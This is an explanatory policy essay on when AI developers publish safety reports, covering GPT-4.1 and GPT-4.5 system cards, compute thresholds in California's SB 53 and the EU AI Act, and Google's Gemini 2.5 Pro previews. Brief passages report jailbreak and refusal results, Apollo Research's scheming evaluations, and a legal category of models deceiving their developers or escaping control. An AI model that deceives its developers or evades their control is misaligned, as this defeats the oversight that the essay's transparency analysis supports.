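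Another difficulty is that a less capable model can be easier to misuse, because an attacker has to get past a model's refusals before its knowledge is of any use. Suppose a strong model could usefully answer 60 out of 100 dangerous questions but refuses nine times in ten, while a weaker one could answer 40 and refuses half the time. If refusals are equally likely on every question, an attacker gets about 6 useful answers from the strong model and 20 from the weaker one. These numbers are invented, but the jailbreak results show that GPT-4.1 and o3 did differ in this way.

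OpenAI has a strong reply on severe harm. When it assessed o3, it also tested "helpful-only" versions, which have their refusals removed. If those versions stay under the High threshold, a less capable model should too, however badly its refusals work. Poor safeguards still matter for less severe harms, such as fraud, harassment and advice on breaking the law, because GPT-4.1 is capable enough to help with them. OpenAI also charged 26% less for a typical query to GPT-4.1 than to GPT-4o, which makes it more affordable to cause these harms in bulk.

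The claim that a full report exists to show severe risk is much harder to defend, because OpenAI's system cards contradict it. OpenAI has said that o3 and o4-mini did not require a Safeguards Report because they did not reach the High threshold, yet it published a long system card for them. The framework passage that the spokesperson cited can therefore explain why GPT-4.1 had no Safeguards Report, but not why it had no system card. The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI describes o3 as the first launch under the new version of the framework, which suggests that GPT-4.1, released two days earlier, came out under the old one.

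Much of each card covers matters other than catastrophic risk. The GPT-4.5 card covers refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts, social bias and whether the model can keep a password secret before it covers severe risks. The password test is very similar to what SplxAI tested. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* also reports results on the harder set of refusal questions, where o3 scores 0.92, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4.1 on the hub. A business choosing between the two models would want those scores when it makes its choice.

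OpenAI seems to accept that these results are useful to the public, since it built the hub to publish them. The hub partly addresses the criticism, but it came 30 days after GPT-4.1's release and contains only what OpenAI calls a "snapshot". OpenAI refers readers to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments for a fuller picture, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

The remaining argument is a good one for not repeating the most expensive tests, and it supports publishing a short document instead of a long one. With little effort, OpenAI could have written a page or two with the jailbreak and refusal scores, a warning about old system prompts, and a statement that o3 is stronger in each of the areas that OpenAI tracks.

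### GPT-4.5 had the same label and got a card

Seven weeks before GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a full card for GPT-4.5, even though it also described that model as not frontier. The first version of the card, dated 27 February 2025, opens its section on severe risks with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) OpenAI adds that GPT-4.5 "does not introduce net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its earlier reasoning models, and that it did worse on most of the tests for severe risk than o1, o3-mini and deep research, a research tool built on a reasoning model.

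OpenAI deleted the line within hours. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) describes the reasons as unclear, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, confirms in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the updated card lacks the line. The deletion might mean that OpenAI thought the description was false, or only that it looked bad for a product that costs many times more than GPT-4o. Either way, whoever drafted the card saw no conflict between calling a model "not frontier" and documenting it at length.

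The documentation was extensive. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks of around 30 minutes. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing a goal by deceiving the people in charge), scored it between GPT-4o and o1. The summary page *GPT-4.5 system card* lists OpenAI's own ratings, which were medium risk for persuasion and for weapons of mass destruction, and low for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed it to deploy a model. It is useful for the public to know that a model that broke no new ground had reached the permitted limit in two categories.

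Some differences between the two models might justify treating them differently. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had ever released, and a model's capabilities are harder to predict when it is trained at a new scale. GPT-4.1 was a cheaper, more practical product, and by then OpenAI had o3 to compare it with. These are reasonable considerations, but they concern uncertainty about a model, which is not what "not a frontier model" means. If not being a frontier model were enough to excuse a developer from publishing, OpenAI would have been excused for GPT-4.5 as well.

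On the day it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because the new model offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 moved from a model with a full system card to one with none.

### Frontier for the industry, the company or one ability

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with its own earlier releases in the GPT-4.5 card, but it defended its decision on GPT-4.1 by citing a clause about the industry as a whole. Judged on overall ability, GPT-4.1 isn't frontier by either standard, because a model that trails o1 and o3-mini in mathematics and science can't be leading the industry in them. But when a company trails its competitors, its new model can beat its earlier ones without leading the industry. Kahn thought OpenAI was losing its lead in February 2025, since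 GPT-4.5 appeared to lag Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

For deciding whether to run new tests, comparing a model with the developer's own models seems more useful than comparing it with competitors' models. A developer knows its own models' weaknesses and has their test results, while a competitor's model may have quite different safeguards. But the result depends on which of the developer's models are included. GPT-4.1 was close to the top of OpenAI's models without extended reasoning, beating GPT-4.5 on three tests and losing on two in the first table above. It ranks much lower when the reasoning models are included.

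Frontier can also refer to a single ability. In that sense, GPT-4.1 was a frontier model for long videos, by OpenAI's account, and GPT-4.5 was one for recalling facts about people, scoring 0.78 against o1's 0.55. Nobody thinks either achievement calls for a report on catastrophic risk. Developers publish dozens of benchmark scores at each launch, and a new model nearly always leads on at least one, so a rule that counted every lead would cover almost every release. A workable rule would count only abilities connected to a danger the developer already tracks. Under that rule, the video score wouldn't have mattered, but OpenAI would at least have had to explain why GPT-4.1's coding score, a record among the company's released models, didn't matter for cyberattacks. OpenAI could probably have given a good explanation two days later by pointing to o3.

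Lambert rejected OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 for a different reason. He estimated that it had about five times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-4 and was trained on twice as much data, so training it took roughly ten times as much computation. It was the largest model the general public had ever been able to try. "GPT-4.5 is a frontier model," he concluded, "but its release is not an exciting one." On this view, the resources used to make a model determine whether it is a frontier model, regardless of its scores.

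## Frontier as an amount of training compute

Lambert judged GPT-4.5 by the resources that went into it, and lawmakers have mostly done the same. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and sets the threshold at 10^26. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. Neither threshold depends on a model's test scores or on what competitors have released.

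### The lines in California and Europe

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes a foundation model as one that learns from broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to forecast the weather would fall outside the law however much compute its training used. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer (Section 22757.11(i)).

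Because the count is cumulative, a developer can't split one large training run into several smaller ones and treat each as a separate model below the threshold. A model's legal status can also change after release, since further training raises the total and nothing lowers it.

The AI Act also counts training compute cumulatively. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. California's SB 53 allows neither adjustment and classifies a model as frontier based on whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is.

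The European duties include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Act does not itself require a public safety report, so California's compute threshold matters more for public documentation.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a large training run will take before the run begins, because it has to reserve chips and prepare data long in advance. This lets SB 53 classify a company as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model for which it has used, "or intends to use", enough compute. A definition based on capability could not apply so early, because developers can't test a model before it exists. It would also be an awkward trigger for testing, since a developer would need to test its model to learn whether testing was required.

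The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The department must consider whether companies can tell early that the law covers them, whether it is simple to determine who is covered, and whether people other than the developer can verify this. A training compute threshold does well on the first criterion, fairly well on the second, and badly on the third.

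The legislature also used compute to limit the law's reach. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it conceded that these companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks that require another law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), amendments made to address opponents' concerns excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and, among other changes, raised the revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million.

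Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Changing the compute threshold therefore requires a new law, even though technical progress can make it outdated in months. New York's bill, as it stood that autumn, also had a compute threshold but applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute.

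### How an update can create a frontier model

A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

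Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, releases it, and some months later trains it further to improve its coding.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
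| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Later update | 1 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The model crosses the European threshold about 14% of the way through pre-training. In California, the developer can release it without a transparency report, but the update, which uses about a tenth of the total compute, then makes it a frontier model.

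SB 53 requires a report for "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The updated model seems to be a new frontier model, because there was no existing frontier model to modify. If so, the developer must produce a report however little the update changed. If an update to a product already on sale didn't count as "new", as the developer might argue from the word's ordinary sense, a model could cross the compute threshold after its release without ever needing a report, and there would be little point in counting later training.

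When a total is this close to the threshold, small counting choices can also change the result. With 38 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the final figure is 9.84 × 10^25, and the law doesn't cover the model. Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes about six. If it trains on every attempt once, generating them uses a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. Leaving that quarter out lowers the final total to 9.7 × 10^25. The most natural reading of "reinforcement learning" includes both steps, but the statute doesn't specify this. It also doesn't mention the compute of any larger model that helped to write the training data.

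### Leading models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released figures that put many of its own models outside the Californian definition. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Kaplan was discussing how laboratories might agree to slow down together, and in particular whether pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could serve as a shared limit.

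SB 53 counts post-training compute, so the figure would be of little use for applying the statute if it left that out. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

Some Claude models were therefore frontier models in the relative sense, at or beyond the best that existed, but not in the legal one. GPT-4.5 showed a mismatch in the other direction, since it was OpenAI's largest model at the time but not its most capable. McCandlish's explanation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), is that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as from more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. (Some companies'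 safety frameworks try to allow for better algorithms by using "effective compute".)

How much of the frontier SB 53 misses depends on which models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from outside the companies, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than that. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably had not. If he is right, the law still covers Anthropic's strongest models and mainly misses models that were impressive when they came out but that others have since overtaken. These are guesses, though. And the later release of a larger model does not reduce the danger that a model posed when it advanced the frontier in the spring.

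According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, but only encourages them to report those involving other models. A lower threshold would not make every break-in reportable, because the law mostly limits the duty to incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

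### What the law requires and what companies publish anyway

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still have a long system card, because Anthropic's promise to publish a document with each new model family has no compute threshold. Kaplan's statement shows that SB 53 did not require what the company published about most of the year's Claude models, but it is not evidence that the company published less about its smaller models.

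Even for a frontier model, the law requires much less than a typical system card contains. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses, and general restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A company with less revenue could comply with a page of basic facts, even if it had spent heavily on one enormous model.

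"Catastrophic" refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps with weapons, carries out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The requirement doesn't cover results on flattery, invented facts or how the model treats teenagers, though these take up much of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

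The legal duty affects the documents' reliability more than their length. A developer must publish its report on a frontier model before or when it deploys the model, whereas a voluntary card can come weeks later. A developer that removes trade secrets from a required report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

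SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. That clause doesn't seem to cover a voluntary card for a smaller model. Another clause prohibits large developers from making false statements about complying with their own frameworks, and it might cover part of such a card. The statute gives no remedy if a company stops publishing cards for models below the compute threshold.

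### Compute as a first filter

Kaplan's disclosure is strong evidence against using 10^26 operations as the only test, but weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter to select models for closer review. Such a filter does more harm by missing a dangerous model than by catching a harmless one, because a later capability test can exempt the harmless model. This is a reason to set the threshold low and let developers argue for an exemption, roughly as the EU does.

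McCandlish similarly wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, but he still supports using training compute. Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers this reasonable. The lower threshold would bring more Claude models under the law, which implies that some of them used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

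Compute is also still some indication of capability at any one time. backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures were bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods that became available afterwards cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 takes more.

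A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training a given model takes less compute. By the same arithmetic, one more threefold improvement would reduce the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 to about 3 × 10^25, well under California's threshold. After three more, even a threshold of 10^25 would be too high to cover such a model. Lowering the threshold would keep it useful for longer, but it would also cover more models that trail far behind the leaders. The revenue condition reduces this drawback because it spares small companies the more demanding part of the report.

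California may soon lower the threshold to 10^25 under AB 1, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would also place outside evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorsed it and expects it to pass in similar form. The state's own review in November made a broader proposal. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If those standards included publishing test results, the compute threshold would matter much less.

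### Who can check the figure

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, even in a transparency report, and a company that estimates that it used 9 × 10^25 operations need not publish a report at all. Laboratories usually keep the number secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing even a rough upper limit had a downside. A compute rule would have made the argument over GPT-4.1 a factual question, but only OpenAI would have known the answer.

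Outside estimates are too rough to replace disclosure. Before Anthropic's statement, Nesov had guessed that Opus 4.x had about 650 billion active parameters and had trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. By the rule of thumb, that comes to 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the legal threshold. The statement led him to revise his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

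SB 53 counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the number format used in training can also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. By Nesov's figures, chips can usually perform twice as many operations in a less precise format as in the standard one, and Nvidia's Rubin chips can perform 4.4 times as many. Someone who knew exactly how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could therefore still misjudge whether the model crosses the threshold if they didn't know the format.

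Evaluators with inside access could do better, and they needn't publish what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access like that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor how the company allocates compute, among other things. The public would probably still have to take much on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Detailed compute figures could easily fit that description.

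Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data, and that auditors check the log. They argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. They designed the method to measure how a company divides its computing between research and other work, so it would need adapting to measure the total for a single model, including a way to convert chip hours into operations. Even with a 6% error, an auditor could not tell whether the updated model in the example above, at 1.02 × 10^26 operations, was over the threshold, but could easily classify a model at 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

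## Release: previews, experimental versions and limited access

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model. But developers usually release a model in stages and label the early stages with terms such as "experimental" or "preview". The best-known dispute over whether an early stage counts as a release concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

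### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer called it "our most intelligent AI model" and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement.

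On the first day, subscribers to the paid tier of Google's chatbot could select the model in the app, and developers could try it in AI Studio, Google's website for testing its models. Access was already fairly open, since Google's *Experimental models*, a help page for developers, describes such models as "available for all users". By 28 March, business customers with access to the chatbot had it too, according to Google's *Weekly Recap* (2025). Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* reports that Google opened it to free users on 29 March, with limits on each person's use. TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions and quotes Google's explanation on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

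On 4 April, according to its developer release notes, Google began selling the March version to developers as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and kept the experimental version available for free. The two names seem to have referred to the same model. When Google revised its model card in May, it explained in a footnote that the model it had previously called "Preview" would now appear as "Experimental (03-25)".

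| Date in 2025 | What users could get | What Google published about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental version, for subscribers and in AI Studio | No card |
| 29 March | The same version, for free users of the chatbot | No card |
| 4 April | The same version, sold to developers as a preview | No card |
| 16 April | No change | Short model card |
| 28 April | No change | 17-page card with dangerous-capability results |
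| 6 May | A new preview version | Updated card, on 9 May |
| 5 June | Another new preview version | Full report still to come |
| 17 June | The 5 June version, now generally available | Technical report |

Google published the first model card 22 days after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) puts its length at six pages, and TIME puts it at eight. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The dangerous-capability results appeared on 28 April, 34 days after the release, and the technical report came out 84 days after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the technical report to late June, but Google's 17 June announcement, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family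 of models* (Doshi, 2025), already directs readers to it.

### Google's reasons for waiting

Tulsee Doshi, who heads product for Gemini, explained to TechCrunch on 3 April why the card was missing. According to TIME, she said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before their production launch. She said Google publishes the card at that launch, with the results of tests it has already run. A spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn the day before that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

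This is partly right. Google replaced the March version after six weeks and the May version after another month, so a long report on either would soon have described a model that was no longer available. But the versions did not differ much. Google announced that the June version had gained 24 points on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. By the standard formula for such rankings, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. Google also treated the March results as good evidence about the May version in every risk area except cyberattacks, so most of those results would still have been useful in May if it had published them in March.

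The claim that the release was limited is harder to accept, because Google had opened the model to all its free users five days before Doshi spoke. The limits on free use restricted how many questions each person could ask but not how many people could use the model, and someone seeking help with a crime may need only a few answers. Within days of the launch, Mowshowitz objected in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that it was "a rather widespread release" despite the label.

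Google's statement about testing also does not show that it finished testing Gemini 2.5 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's developers run development evaluations throughout training to track progress. A separate group runs assurance evaluations on the trained model, using questions the developers have not seen, and Google uses the results in deciding whether to release it. These evaluations mostly test whether a model follows Google's content rules, and Google lists its dangerous-capability evaluations separately. In the May version of the card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical threshold, but it gave no date for the tests of Gemini 2.5 itself. Google could have released the model based on its predecessor's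 results and finished the new tests afterwards.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, wrote on X that the missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He also gave a more innocent possible explanation, that Google had finished testing but now withheld results until a model was available to all users. Google has published nothing that rules out either explanation.

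The inference from Gemini 2.0 turned out to be correct, since the new model reached no critical threshold. But it reached the alarm level for help with cyberattacks, and Google thought a revision within a few months might cross the critical threshold. The model's hacking ability was still limited. In one set of tests, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges but only 1 of 13 hard ones. Still, Google published the alarm result only after free users had had the model for weeks, and outsiders would want to know promptly about an alarm that makes a developer speed up its protections.

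General availability is a particularly weak trigger for the full report. *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), describes the 17 June version as having "no changes" from the 5 June preview. Doshi named Snap among the companies that had already been using the latest versions in their own products for weeks. The model therefore had the same capabilities on 17 June as the day before, and many of the same users, but Google now assured customers that it would stay as it was. That assurance is a sensible reason to publish a reference document that day, because the document won't immediately go out of date, but it doesn't justify holding back safety results until then.

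Google planned to publish the full report once per model family. Bankston also worried that this might mean no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, even though further training can change a model's behavior considerably.

### The reply that exposure creates the risk

In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The central argument of PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) is that a developer has deployed a frontier system "in every meaningful sense" once it is open to the whole internet. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when.

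Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had made a similar comparison to cars and planes in April. Both comparisons are a little unfair, because Google had done at least some testing. A closer one would be a manufacturer that runs crash tests but publishes the results only after selling the car for a month. Buyers in that month might be perfectly safe, but they would have to trust the manufacturer without seeing the results.

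The critics are right that calling a model experimental does not reduce the risk of misuse. What an attacker can do with a model depends on its abilities, which requests it refuses and how easily the attacker can get access, and the label changes none of these. The label may do more to prevent accidents. A hospital that reads "not for production use" will probably keep the model out of its record system, and fewer people will rely on its mistakes. That benefit shrinks when Google puts an experimental model in a consumer app and advertises it as the company's most intelligent.

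Google's position was weaker on the part of the complaint about who had done the testing. The April card mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August Google told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said it had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but only after 25 March. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes bringing in independent groups, including "a government body", for models with new capabilities or significantly better performance. Google advertised this model as leading the industry's benchmarks, so it surely qualified. If the institute sees such a model only after the public does, its findings can't influence the decision to release it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the late card as a breach of the pledge's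 spirit, and Google's silence about government testers as an explicit breach.

Google responded to the letter by saying that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" and that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A strict launch-day deadline may lead staff to rush the tests so they can finish a long report on time. To avoid this, a developer could publish a short card on launch day, with the results that justified the release and a list of the tests still running, and publish the long report later.

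The label can't fully explain Google's delay. TIME notes that OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its deep research tool in February 2025, and that Elon Musk's xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its July release.

### What the labels change in practice

Developers choose these labels, and no outside body defines them. The table gives their usual meanings, with Google's definitions where it has them.

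| Label | Who can use the model | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Often anyone, within tight limits | Often free | Not meant for production; the developer may replace it without notice |
| Preview | Often anyone | Usually paid | Google now allows production use and promises two weeks' notice before withdrawal |
| Research preview | Varies; GPT-4.5 went to paying customers | Varies | The developer presents it as a way to learn how people use the model |
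| Beta | Varies | Varies | Users should expect faults and changes |
| Limited access | Organisations or people the developer has chosen | Varies | By agreement with each user |

Even within one company, the meanings of these terms have changed. In 2024, Google's help page treated experimental models as a kind of preview, not for production use, and AI Studio labeled them "Preview". By July 2026, Google had separated the two categories, and its list of models described a preview as one that "may be used for production". Google has also used both "beta" and "public preview" for a new developer interface it launched in December 2025. Eight days after the launch, it made a change that could break software built on the interface.

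Of the three labels, only limited access necessarily changes who can use the model. It lets a developer check users' identities, monitor what they do and cut off anyone who misuses the model. The developer can also give trusted users capabilities that the public doesn't get, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Calling a model a preview or experimental doesn't show what safeguards it has. An experimental model may have the same refusals and monitoring as a finished one, or weaker ones that the developer is still adjusting.

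Developers sometimes suggest that an early release is easy to undo, but so is any release of a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Google switched off the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 26 June 2025, and could have done the same to the generally available version. Turning a model off prevents further use but doesn't take back the answers people already have. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so an "experimental" download would be harder to undo than a finished product available only online.

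Frequent replacement also makes it harder to match documents to models. On 6 May 2025, Google redirected requests for the preview dated 25 March to the new version. Customers who had chosen the older model by its date got the new one instead, and for three days the public model card covered only the withdrawn model.

### When the law counts a model as released

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts a frontier model as deployed once the developer lets a third party use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software, even if the release is labelled a preview or experimental. The definition has no minimum number of users and no price condition, so giving the model to a single customer can be enough. The one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

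The exception applies most clearly when a developer asks an outside laboratory to test a model before launch. Experimental releases, as Google describes them, are a harder case, because collecting feedback to improve a model could count as developing it. The wording refers to the purpose of making the model available, so the developer's reasons seem to matter more than the user's. But every developer learns from its users, and if that were enough, the exception would cover almost every release. The word "primary" seems intended to prevent this. A court would presumably look at whether the developer chose people to test the model, asked them to report back, charged them, or advertised the model as a product. Opening a model to every user of a popular chatbot looks like deployment by most of these measures, and selling it to developers looks even more like deployment.

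If the statute had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had used enough training compute, Google would therefore probably have owed its report on 25 March, and by 4 April at the latest. California did not enact the law until that September. Under the law, general availability has no special status, so a developer that has already reported on a preview does not need to report again when it removes the preview label from an unchanged model.

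This leaves a gap when access grows. Suppose a developer gives a model to 50 vetted companies and concludes in its published report that the risk is low because it knows every user. Three months later, it opens the same model to everyone. The main reason for that conclusion no longer holds, but the model is neither new nor modified, so the wording doesn't clearly require another report.

Use by the developer's own staff isn't deployment either, because staff are not third parties. A large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

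The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free experimental version therefore qualifies if a company supplies it to Europeans as part of its business. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Google's argument about feedback would probably be weaker in Europe than in California, because collecting ordinary users' reactions looks much more like a real-world test than laboratory work.

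| Kind of access | Deployed in California? | Placed on the EU market? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff only | No | Usually not |
| Outside experts who test the model | No | Probably not |
| Chosen companies that use it in their work | Yes | Yes, if the developer supplies it in the EU |
| Free experimental version for everyone | Probably | Yes, if the developer supplies it in the EU |
| Paid preview | Yes | Yes, if the developer supplies it in the EU |

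### Previews that came with documents

A month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview with a full system card, which showed that a developer can document an early version on time. OpenAI wrote no system card for GPT-4.1, a finished product, so the stage of release did not determine whether either model got one.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but still published a system card. Limited access reduces the risk, since most people can't misuse the model themselves or be harmed by using it, but it also makes the card more valuable to outsiders. Independent researchers can probe a publicly available model within hours and publish what they find. If access is limited, the developer's document may be nearly all that everyone else has to go on, including people whose computer systems the model could help someone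 attack.

OpenAI published two cards for GPT-5.6, one for the preview in June 2026 and one in July, which is a good way to document a model as access grows. The first card can describe the model and the safeguards for a small group, and the second can add later test results and explain why the safeguards are sufficient for everybody. Readers can also compare the two cards to see what the developer learned in between, which a single report at general availability would not show.

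Google also changed its practice of waiting for a production launch before publishing a model card. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison linked to its model card the same day in *418 posts tagged “google”*. Under the old practice, the model would have had no card, because Google shut the preview down on 9 March 2026, after 111 days, and its release notes list no stable version. Google gave customers 11 days' notice and directed them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, another preview.

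Previews have become Google's normal way of releasing models. Between 19 February and 15 April 2026, its release notes list ten new preview models, counting two music generators separately, and no new stable Gemini model. Most of the ten handle speech, images, video or music, and few people would expect a long report on weapons risks for those. Gemini 3.1 Pro is different because it was the strongest general-purpose model on the list. It was still labelled a preview in July, five months after its release.

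The release notes cover features, names and shutdown dates, not safety documents, so they don't show whether each 2026 preview had a card on its first day. A customer would have to search for each model's card separately, which takes more effort as releases speed up. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, came only three weeks after its predecessor, while Google repeatedly delayed its latest flagship Pro model.

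## Capability gain: what triggers new tests under company frameworks

A developer that releases a model every few weeks can't repeat its slowest dangerous-capability evaluations each time, so companies' safety frameworks include rules for when old results are no longer good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which METR identifies as the first three companies with detailed frameworks, all initially required new tests when "effective compute" grew by a set multiple. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both dropped that threshold and relied mainly on their own judgement of whether a model had become significantly more capable.

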